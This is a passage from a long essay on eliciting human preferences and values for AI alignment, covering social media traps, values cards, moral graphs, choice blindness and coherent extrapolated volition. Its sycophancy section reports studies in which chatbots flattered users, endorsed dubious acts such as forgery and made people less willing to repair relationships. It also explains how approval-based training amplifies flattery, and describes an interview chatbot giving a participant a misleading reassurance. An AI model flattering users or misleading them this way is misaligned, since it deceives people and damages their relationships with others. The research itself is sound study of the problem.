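Better weights wouldn't help when the option someone prefers never appears on their phone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students in 2023 how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and taking a sum of money. A computer would later draw a real offer for one student at each university, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

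Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok alone and $47 to quit Instagram alone. Most economists would conclude that the platforms are worth about that much to them. But if all participating students at the university were to quit together, the average TikTok user would pay $24 to make it happen, and the average Instagram user would pay $6.

These answers are consistent if staying off the platform is unpleasant when everyone else is on it. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it. Being the only one to leave would make that user another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. For Instagram, the figures are $6 and $47, for a total of $53.

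| Situation on campus | Worth to the average TikTok user | Worth to the average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except this student | −$79 | −$53 |

Each student does better by staying on a social media platform, whatever they think of it, but the average student would be better off if it disappeared. In a 2026 brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn and colleagues report that fear of missing out was the most common reason users who wished a platform gone kept using it. Among these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave it as their main reason.

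A company could record every tap on campus without discovering this preference, because no phone has a button that turns TikTok off for everybody. A preferentist can still accept it as a preference once somebody has asked students about it. It also doesn't imply inner conflict. A student with perfect self-control could use TikTok every day, fully endorse doing so while her friends are there, and still want it switched off for everybody.

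The value is relational because it depends on what other people do, but it needn't involve caring about anyone in particular. The sums of money don't show whether a given student wanted more time with friends or was tired of feeling left out.

Only 57% of the students who used TikTok and 46% of those who used Instagram agreed to take part, which left 371 and 235 in the main analysis. Those who refused may have been the ones who most wanted to keep their accounts. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The students also put the chance that the campus-wide Instagram shutdown would happen at only about 45%. Those who thought it more likely put a lower value on the platform's existence, so this doubt probably made the results too mild. A general dislike of phones doesn't explain the results, because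 students in a parallel experiment wanted to keep map apps, both for themselves and for everyone else.

### Assistants that take the user's side

When Ana asks an assistant about the quarrel, someone else has a stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. They examined how often assistants side with the user and how this affects people.

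Researchers gave requests for advice and descriptions of people's conduct to 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the community had judged that the poster behaved badly. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly dubious actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

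The flattery isn't always obvious. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and wrote that they seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The university reports that users apparently couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable, partly because the models seldom wrote outright that the user was right.

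Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, all taken from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported what they had done or criticised it. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to take the participant's side or not to. Compared with people who got the critical version, those who got the flattering one answered like this:

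| | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. With the critical version, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared to 50% with the flattering version. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

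If Ana rated two such replies to her message, she would probably prefer the one that made her less likely to ring her brother. That would leave him worse off, but her ratings wouldn't show it. These experiments show more clearly than the others on phones, feeds and assistants that what people prefer can damage their relationships.

The results are less clear about reflective values, because Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they wanted an adviser who would take their side regardless. But many participants called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion, much as Sam thought he was eating avocado. If so, their ratings are weak evidence that they like flattery, and somewhat better evidence that they value honesty but didn't notice it was missing.

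The results are hard to translate into advice for two reasons. First, the experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Second, nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. If Ana apologises after every quarrel because her brother has taught her to, she might be better off with an assistant that made her less willing to apologise.

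In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng argued that people are sycophantic too, so a panel of strangers on the internet may be a poor standard for how much agreement is too much. Meng also worried that an assistant trained to disagree more might seem less empathetic, and that fewer people would use it (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

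In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. People expect an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider to differ in how often they agree and how often they correct, and often treat one chatbot as several of these at once. The researchers had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because users tend to see AI as objective, and paid online workers gave similar verdicts. Cheng and colleagues accepted that close friends might have judged differently, but left open in which direction.

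Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure more than it weakens the experiments. If Cheng and colleagues had compared the models with best friends, the gap might have shrunk or disappeared. But the experiments compared two randomly assigned replies, so the effect they found on people's willingness to make up doesn't depend on how often friends flatter each other. Friends who always took Ana's side might do the same harm to her relationship with her brother.

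In the first of the three experiments, half the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral, regardless of whether they took the participant's side. Tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up, so a reply that disagrees can be kind and still have the same effect on both. But warmth didn't significantly raise the ratings either, so a gentler tone may not win back the approval lost through honesty.

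### How approval becomes flattery

Participants liked the flattering replies only slightly more. Even a small preference could matter. If raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices will score flattering answers higher than frank ones by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

RLHF then weighs this score against τ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If engineers measure the drift in the usual way, the best balance has an exact formula, in which the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of

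exp(difference in score / τ)

With τ at 0.1, the factor is nearly 60, so a system that began by flattering half the time would end up flattering 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and a larger τ would reduce the flattery. But the calculation shows that training on approval can produce an assistant that hardly ever disagrees, even when only 60% of raters prefer flattery.

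Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably pushed models towards appeasement in this way, though they didn't train any models to test this. Approval can't be the only cause, because many language models are already sycophantic before anyone trains them on ratings. Reinforcement learning makes some models considerably more sycophantic, but leaves others unchanged or makes them less so. A model trained on a great deal of polite human conversation would have many examples of flattery to imitate.

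Developers can also step in when the result becomes embarrassing. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after it made the chatbot "dangerously" sycophantic, in the words of a BBC headline. Several of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the 49% doesn't describe today's assistants. The experiments on people will stay relevant for longer, because they depend on how readers respond to a supportive reply, whichever model wrote it.

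### Companions and mood

In August 2026, Yutong Zhang, Diyi Yang and others published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), people who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used them for other purposes, and the association was stronger among heavier users and those who confided more. Light use for work, fun or curiosity had no such association.

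Another explanation is that unhappy people look for company. The researchers found that people with fewer friends were somewhat more likely to use the chatbots in this way. Even if the chatbots cause some of the unhappiness, low mood doesn't show that people reject their choice to use them. A lonely widower might report low spirits, know that the chatbot isn't helping much, and still endorse talking to it as the best way he has to spend his evenings.

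Random assignment can deal with the first problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal signals to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned each participant to one strength. Differences between the groups therefore can't come from lonelier people choosing a more relationship-seeking AI.

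A trial like this can separate *wanting*, the urge to go on with something, from *liking*, the enjoyment of it. If people kept coming back to the clingy version more eagerly while enjoying it less, that would be a warning sign, since cigarettes work in much the same way. But both measures concern first-order attitudes. Frankfurt's willing addict could want the drug more than he enjoys it and still be glad of the craving. To find a conflict with reflective values, researchers would have to ask participants whether they were glad to have the urge.

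### When stated wishes are the worse guide

The same studies also contain good reasons to be careful about having AI systems simply trust what people say over what they do.

Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users what they mainly used it for, and 12% said companionship. But when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, just over half used a term like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Hundreds of users also shared their chat sessions, more than 80% of which centred on emotional or social support. A developer who relied on the 12% figure would have badly misunderstood what people were doing. Still, SmarterArticles goes too far in concluding that the behaviour is the data and the survey only a story about it, since someone can open the app for fun and end up talking about their troubles, and the people who donated their chats may not be typical.

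People can be wrong about the facts of their habits and still know what they want to be guided by. Ana may underestimate her scrolling by an hour and still be right that she would rather read. Psychologists have also found limits to how well people know what they want. Answers to questions that mix habits and wants, such as "Why do you use this app?", are unreliable evidence of either.

The students' answers about TikTok also depended on how the researchers asked. In the choices with money at stake, 60% of its users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33% said yes when asked outright whether they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the difference was in the other direction, at 46% and 57%. The questions aren't equivalent, since a student might want a four-week break from TikTok without wanting it abolished. Still, whether most users seem to want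 TikTok gone depends on which question is used.

People may also sincerely want things that are bad for their relations with others. Milli and colleagues used participants' answers to build a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were as common as in Twitter's feed. A feed like that might make Ana feel much better but leave her understanding her brother's politics even less.

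The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose. When a reader wanted two tweets equally and the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This improvement came from a rule the researchers added, which nothing in the readers' stated wishes called for.

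The time limits people set for themselves give the strongest reason to overrule their clicks. People set these limits before the temptation arrived, would give up money to keep them, and left them in place for weeks when they could have removed them by the next morning. They had ample opportunity to change their minds. A two-second survey answer about the twentieth tweet in a row doesn't give a comparable reason. Some clicks deserve more weight than that answer, because reposting something under one's own name takes at least a moment's thought about what one wants to endorse.

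## Can people be asked for the values they stand by?

Someone who has to judge twenty tweets in a row has little time to think about what she values. An interviewer could give her more time, ask for her reasons, and read her answer back to check whether she still agrees with it. Language models have made such interviews cheap enough to try with hundreds of people.

### From slogans to attention

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method called *moral graph elicitation*, intended to produce a target for training AI that comes from ordinary people and that anyone can inspect. Each participant picks a question that somebody might ask ChatGPT and says what the reply should take into account. In the trial, participants chose from three questions, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old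 won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters had at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Participants tend to start with a rule or a slogan. To get at what is behind it, a chatbot running on GPT-4 may ask what good the rule protects, when the participant last acted on it, or whom they admire for living by it. It follows each of these questions by asking what the participant, or the person they admire, paid attention to when choosing.

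Klingefjord and colleagues call the answers *attentional policies*, and keep only those that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second check reflects what they cherish. The idea comes from Taylor's account of strong evaluation. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of such policies that a person often uses together in a particular kind of choice. The chatbot writes up the value as a *values card*, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of the policies, and the participant can ask for changes.

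The format makes it harder to mistake a shared word for a shared value. If two people both say "honesty", but one attends to how strong her evidence is and the other to whether her words match her feelings, they would get different cards.

### A card for Ana

Suppose Ana tells the chatbot that she wants less screen time. It asks what she would do instead, and she says she would read. It asks her to remember a good evening, and she describes a Sunday in January when she read until the room got cold. She had forgotten about work, she stopped when she felt like it, and at breakfast she was still thinking about one scene. She also slept well, and the book was due back at the library on Monday.

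The chatbot leaves out the library, which mattered only as a deadline. When it asks about sleep, she says she reads just as gladly on holiday, when she can lie in, so it leaves that out too. It then offers her this card:

> *Absorbed evenings.* Help Ana spend her evenings on things she can lose herself in by choice.
>
> - Times when she forgets about her own day
> - Whether she went looking for this or it simply appeared
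> - Whether she decides when to stop
> - Scenes or ideas that stay with her the next morning

Suppose she asks her assistant for something to do before bed. "Less screen time" would rule out a novel on her phone but allow an hour of flicking through a magazine she doesn't like. An assistant following the card would suggest the novel, and might also suggest a long documentary. The language models in the Deep Value Benchmark seldom used a value to explain a pattern of choices, and with a card the assistant would not have to guess the value behind hers.

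The card also depends heavily on what the chatbot asked. If it had asked about a good evening with her phone, Ana might have remembered laughing at videos while on a call with a friend, and the card might have been about companionship.

### Which value is wiser?

Collecting cards doesn't settle which one an AI system should follow when they conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants to compare values rather than vote on them, because a vote would select the most popular values and lose whatever a few people had learned from unusual experience.

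They first merge duplicate cards, counting two as the same value if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things. They then define one value as wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This might be because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one against something else that matters.

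Few people could apply that definition to two cards on their own, so GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to the other. In one example, a parent trying to instil discipline realises that the point was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get there. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old card to the new one and label it with the context. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*.

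To find the best card for a context, they use PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It models a reader who starts at a random card and keeps following arrows to wiser ones. In the usual version, the reader jumps to a random card 15% of the time, and also whenever a card has no arrow leading out. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends there.

Suppose participants have compared four values for advising someone who is angry with a relative. They think "Hear both sides" is wiser than "Take her side" and wiser than "Keep the peace", and that "Repair the tie" is wiser than "Hear both sides". The scores are:

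| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take her side | 0 | 12.5% |
| Keep the peace | 0 | 12.5% |
| Hear both sides | 2 | 33.8% |
| Repair the tie | 1 | 41.2% |

"Repair the tie" wins with a single arrow because that arrow comes from a card that beat two others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. But nobody in the example compared "Repair the tie" with "Take her side", so the method assumes that people who did would favour repair. The researchers found that this assumption seemed to hold over one step, and think it needs more testing.

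### Five hundred Americans

The trial had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small loop that the researchers ignored.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People who began with a slogan were as likely as anyone else to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on a platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The moral graph did better than this platform on every question about whether people trusted the process and felt represented.

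One result, limited to one card on one question, supports the hope that the graph can identify relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this card rose to the top of the PageRank scores but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Nobody had specified whom the system should treat as an expert.

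Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people where their own value had ended up, alongside one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, and 89% agreed that the position was fair. At one point the researchers describe this as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That overstates the result, because people can accept the position as fair without thinking that the winning value is better than theirs.

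The stories are also a weak point. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit that a convincing story might sway people. To test this, some participants would need to read an equally convincing story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline.

A transcript in the paper's appendix shows how much an interview can uncover and how it can go wrong. The participant began by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was at college and thinking mostly of herself. She had since changed her mind. The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a religion she thought false. The chatbot replied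 that the card was personal to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and submitted the card.

That reassurance was misleading, since the graph is meant to shape how a model answers everybody. The card didn't mention her condition either, although she had stated it three times.

### What plain text leaves out

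In 2025 Edelman and colleagues, a group that includes all three designers of the moral graph, proposed a broader research programme around what they call *thick models of value*. A thick model specifies what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. Rankings don't do this, nor does the plain text that developers increasingly use to tell AI systems how to behave.

Text can at least include reasons, but it doesn't have to. One public consultation on a chatbot's principles produced the statement "The AI should be fun". Even a sensible instruction can be ambiguous. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which it should do. If the developer adds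 another principle after something goes wrong, it is hard to predict how the two will interact.

Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of structure that could reduce this freedom:

- A limit on what can count as a value, such as the rule that excluded Ana's library deadline.
- A link to practice, so that a value has to come from a situation someone has faced, and a norm from a community that actually follows it.
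- A test of fitness, such as whether something still seems good from several people's points of view, or whether people could justify it to each other.
- An account of improvement, which distinguishes learning something from merely changing one's mind.

They compare this structure to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say. The comparison slightly understates how much the structure limits which values people can express. For example, they exclude "acquiring wealth" because they consider it only a means to other things, which rules out the view that building a fortune is a fine way to spend a life.

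A values card is also a few lines of text that a language model has to interpret, so the contrast with text is less sharp than it sounds. A card leaves less room for interpretation than "be helpful", and it is easier to check a reply against, but few experiments have tested whether it makes an AI system behave better. In their own comparison of the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations". The moral graph trial ended before anyone had trained a model on the result.

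### What one person means by "respect"

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used interviews to build reward models for individual people. Their 21 participants watched a blue agent gather apples and litter on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and judged whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully.

The system starts with a few clips that are as different as possible, and the user explains whether each shows respect. A language model then guesses which features the user is going by, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It suggests others to consider, such as whether it picks up litter, and the user says whether these matter. Next, the system looks for the clip it is least sure about:

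uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the system gives one clip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2. If it gives another clip 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, so it asks the user about the second clip. The system then includes the whole conversation in the prompt for a language model that judges new clips on the user's behalf.

This model scored 68% on new clips, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective step and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the two systems scored 65% and 53%.

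The participants used 12 features to judge respect. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three people used seven features each, and only two people used the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's pooled judgements did no better than chance. Averaging their judgements would have produced a notion of respect that none of them held.

But conversation isn't always the best way to learn. People agreed more about the car, and there a simple network trained on 30 of one person's decisions reached 79%, compared with 65% from conversation, though the conversational system had seen only six examples per person. Conversation seems most useful when people differ a lot and examples are scarce.

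It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reflection. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) report the same scores in an earlier version of the work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, and say that the comparison system received only what people had said before they reflected, so it may have had less information. Participants also judged the test clips after the conversation, when several of them had changed their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions, so for those participants the reflective system was predicting judgements it had influenced.

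### Guessing values from a month of chat

An AI system might be able to infer someone's values from ordinary conversation, without interviewing them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend. They sent it an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. Day's instructions didn't mention values. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to a 57-question survey of values.

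On a six-point scale, the model matched people's own answers 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two sets of random answers spread evenly over the scale would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. So the model had learned something about these people, but not much. When the 20 people compared two unlabelled charts, one based on the model's answers and one on their own, 15 preferred the one based on their own.

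Many of the errors came from what people had or hadn't happened to talk about. The model took one man's mention of a cheap but good kebab as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. Another man had rated his country's security and stability at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. If Ana spent a month telling Day about her brother and never mentioned the friends she gets on with, a model could easily infer that friendship matters little to her.

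The survey wasn't a perfect standard. Some participants realised they had misread its questions, and a Korean participant said she tended to choose answers near the middle. In those cases the model may have been more accurate than the survey.

But people could also be too ready to believe the model. When the man who had rated security at 5 read the model's explanation for its rating of 2, he started to agree: "I just don't think about it." Perhaps he had discovered something about himself. Or perhaps he doesn't think about security because he lives somewhere safe, and he began to disown a value he held because the explanation was fluent.

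### When giving reasons misleads

Psychologists have found similar problems in studies that didn't involve AI. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before they rated it, while the others answered questions on an unrelated subject. The ratings of students who wrote down reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

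People can disagree with experts without being wrong about their own taste, so this doesn't prove that giving reasons misled anyone. A later experiment instead measured how satisfied people were with their own choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson and five co-authors let students choose a poster to take home. Some posters showed paintings by artists such as Monet, and others were humorous. Of the students who simply chose, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who first explained their likes and dislikes. When the researchers phoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their posters.

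Wilson and his co-authors think that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a cat picture is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. The students then chose the poster that fitted their reasons, and after it had been on the wall for a few weeks, their original feelings returned.

People may also defend choices they never made. In a 2005 study of what they called *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% if swaps they later said they had suspected are included. One participant explained that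 they liked earrings, but the woman they had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

People can also miss changes to their stated moral opinions. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had written a few minutes earlier.

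*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeats the experiment with the kind of ratings used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses, and the researchers swapped the chosen response on 200 trials. The raters showed choice blindness too. But some who reported nothing odd still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a written explanation sometimes preserved a preference the rater had lost track of. Choice blindness is a poor argument for going back to ratings, because it affects them too.

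The experiments are a more direct problem for values cards, because people answer questions like "What did you pay attention to when you chose?" with whatever sounds plausible. Ana may list the scene she remembered at breakfast because she thinks a reader would say that.

Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that a card needn't report the past accurately. Ana can treat it as a statement of what she wants to attend to from now on, which makes it more like a policy in Bratman's sense. The policy would be no less hers if she were wrong about why she enjoyed that Sunday. But she might have adopted it in five minutes to satisfy a chatbot, and she might drop it within a week.

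Jam and posters are also matters of taste that most people have never had to explain. In a 1989 study, Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that giving reasons disrupted people's attitudes mainly when they knew little about the subject. Ana has known her brother all her life and has probably thought many times about what she owes him.

### Can a better interview help?

The poster experiment suggests asking more than once. A value that appears only while someone is explaining themselves may be gone three weeks later, so an assistant could wait that long and ask again before relying on it. But repetition wouldn't filter out the guilt that Ana's parents gave her about screens, which would turn up in every session. The first interview can also influence what someone says in the second, making the two agree. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had accepted a false record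 of their political opinions still leaned towards it a week later. And if Ana voices different values to different people, three sessions with the same assistant won't reveal that.

Concrete cases help in a different way. Several people in Blair and colleagues' study began with a simple rule about respect and revised it when they saw a clip that the rule handled badly. But concrete cases alone don't stop people from inventing reasons, as the students in the jam experiment did even though they had tasted the jam. Cases are more useful as a test. An assistant could use Ana's card to predict which of ten new evenings she would be glad of, then ask her. If it got only six right, the card would need more work, even if she liked the wording.

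Letting people correct the record is fair to them, and the moral graph trial and Yun and colleagues' interviews both gave participants a chance to object. But choice blindness shows why people's approval isn't enough to establish that the record is accurate. In the moral graph trial, 95% of people said that the merged version of their card represented them well. That figure would be stronger evidence if some of them had first received a stranger's card, to see how many approved of it. Yun and colleagues ran a similar check by having participants compare their own chart with its opposite, without labels. It would also help to have people write down their own answer before they see the machine's, so they can compare the two.

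The strongest check is to ask people what they think after they have lived with the result. The researchers in the poster experiment had to phone people later to find out that reasons had misled them. An assistant could suggest novels to Ana for a month and then ask whether she wants it to carry on. It should ask whether she stands by the change, not whether her mood has improved. This works for novels because she can easily try them and stop. But she can't send her brother two different letters and keep the one that turned out better, so for a decision like that the assistant has to rely on what she thinks beforehand.

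## Should AI follow what people would want after ideal reflection?

If Ana has misunderstood why her brother stopped ringing, she may approve of a letter to him that she would be ashamed of once she learned the truth. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore favour *idealisation*, which means looking beyond what people endorse now to what they would want if they were better informed or had reflected for longer.

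Idealisation might also help where people's considered values are a bad guide. Huckleberry Finn thought things over and decided to turn Jim in, and Hill's deferential wife was glad to serve her husband. Its defenders can say that Huck would have decided differently if he had thought more clearly, and that the wife might have too if she had known what other lives were like.

### Ideal advisers

A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to them.

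In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure for ideal reflection, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Brandt considers a desire rational if it survives this process. If Ana's guilt about screens is left over from her parents' disapproval, it might fade once she saw clearly where it came from, while her love of novels would presumably stay.

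But informed people don't need the same things as uninformed people. In an example from crazy88, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person would already know them and have no wish to look them up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser to the actual self. On his view, as Zhuang puts it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of them would want their actual self to desire it.

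Michael Smith takes a similar approach in his theory of what people have reason to do, using Watson's example of a man who has just lost a squash match. If he were perfectly calm, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is furious and would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his calm self would advise him to leave the court. Likewise, an ideal Ana might keep her phone by the bed because she never overuses it, but she would tell the actual Ana to leave hers in the kitchen.

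David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies these improvements. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch could get wrong. But in these theories the adviser's wishes *make* something good for Ana. Without an independent fact about her good, it is unclear why being well informed should matter. One possible answer is the philosopher James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is good, which Shemmer discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011). This view explains why information helps, but it gives up the idea that a person's wants determine their good.

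A better reply is that we can distrust wants that rest on mistakes without having a theory of the good. Sam, for example, wanted something because he mistook it for avocado. This reply justifies correcting Ana's factual errors, but it gives much less support to changing her character or letting her think for a thousand years.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for idealisation in AI goes much further than that. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want under improved conditions. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains the motive by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and given it their own values. It would have arranged glorious deaths in battle for everyone. Our values may look just as bad to our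 descendants, so it would be unwise to give the AI a fixed list of them.

The definition has eight clauses:

| Clause | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Correct people's mistakes. Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. |
| "Thought faster" | Give people more and better thinking. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week. |
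| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Respect what people want to want. Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing. |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Include people's influence on each other, instead of imagining each of them deciding alone in a padded cell. |
| "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, leave their options open. |
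| "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act on strong agreement. A strong, clear wish of 10% of people may counter a weak, confused one of 60%. |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Leave out desires that people wouldn't want the AI to count. |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself. |

The clause about Fred's hatred is close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. The clause about growing up together makes the proposal partly relational. Left alone with her grievances, Ana might only become better at arguing for them, whereas if she grew up farther with her brother, she would have to answer him. But the relationship matters only as a condition of good reflection, and the final standard is still what people wish. What they wish also depends on whom they grow up with. A deferential wife who grew up farther with the same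 husband might become more deferential.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until they have one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The greater these are, the more cautious the AI should be, especially about taking action. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand is a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them.

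Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about caution to optional features of a pleasant society, because they might have made it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

It is also unclear how anyone could check the result. Arbital points out that Greeks who looked at the extrapolation before running it would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths. Overruling it would have defeated its purpose, but without looking, they couldn't have caught a programming error. Arbital also considers the possibility that 90% of humanity would, even after ideal reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. Its remedy is to extrapolate the wishes of the AI project's contributors separately and give them a veto. This may be wise, but it means even the proposal's supporters would not accept every result of humanity's ideal reflection.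 Arbital says nobody should try the proposal with the first advanced AI they build.

### Can one adviser compare every life?

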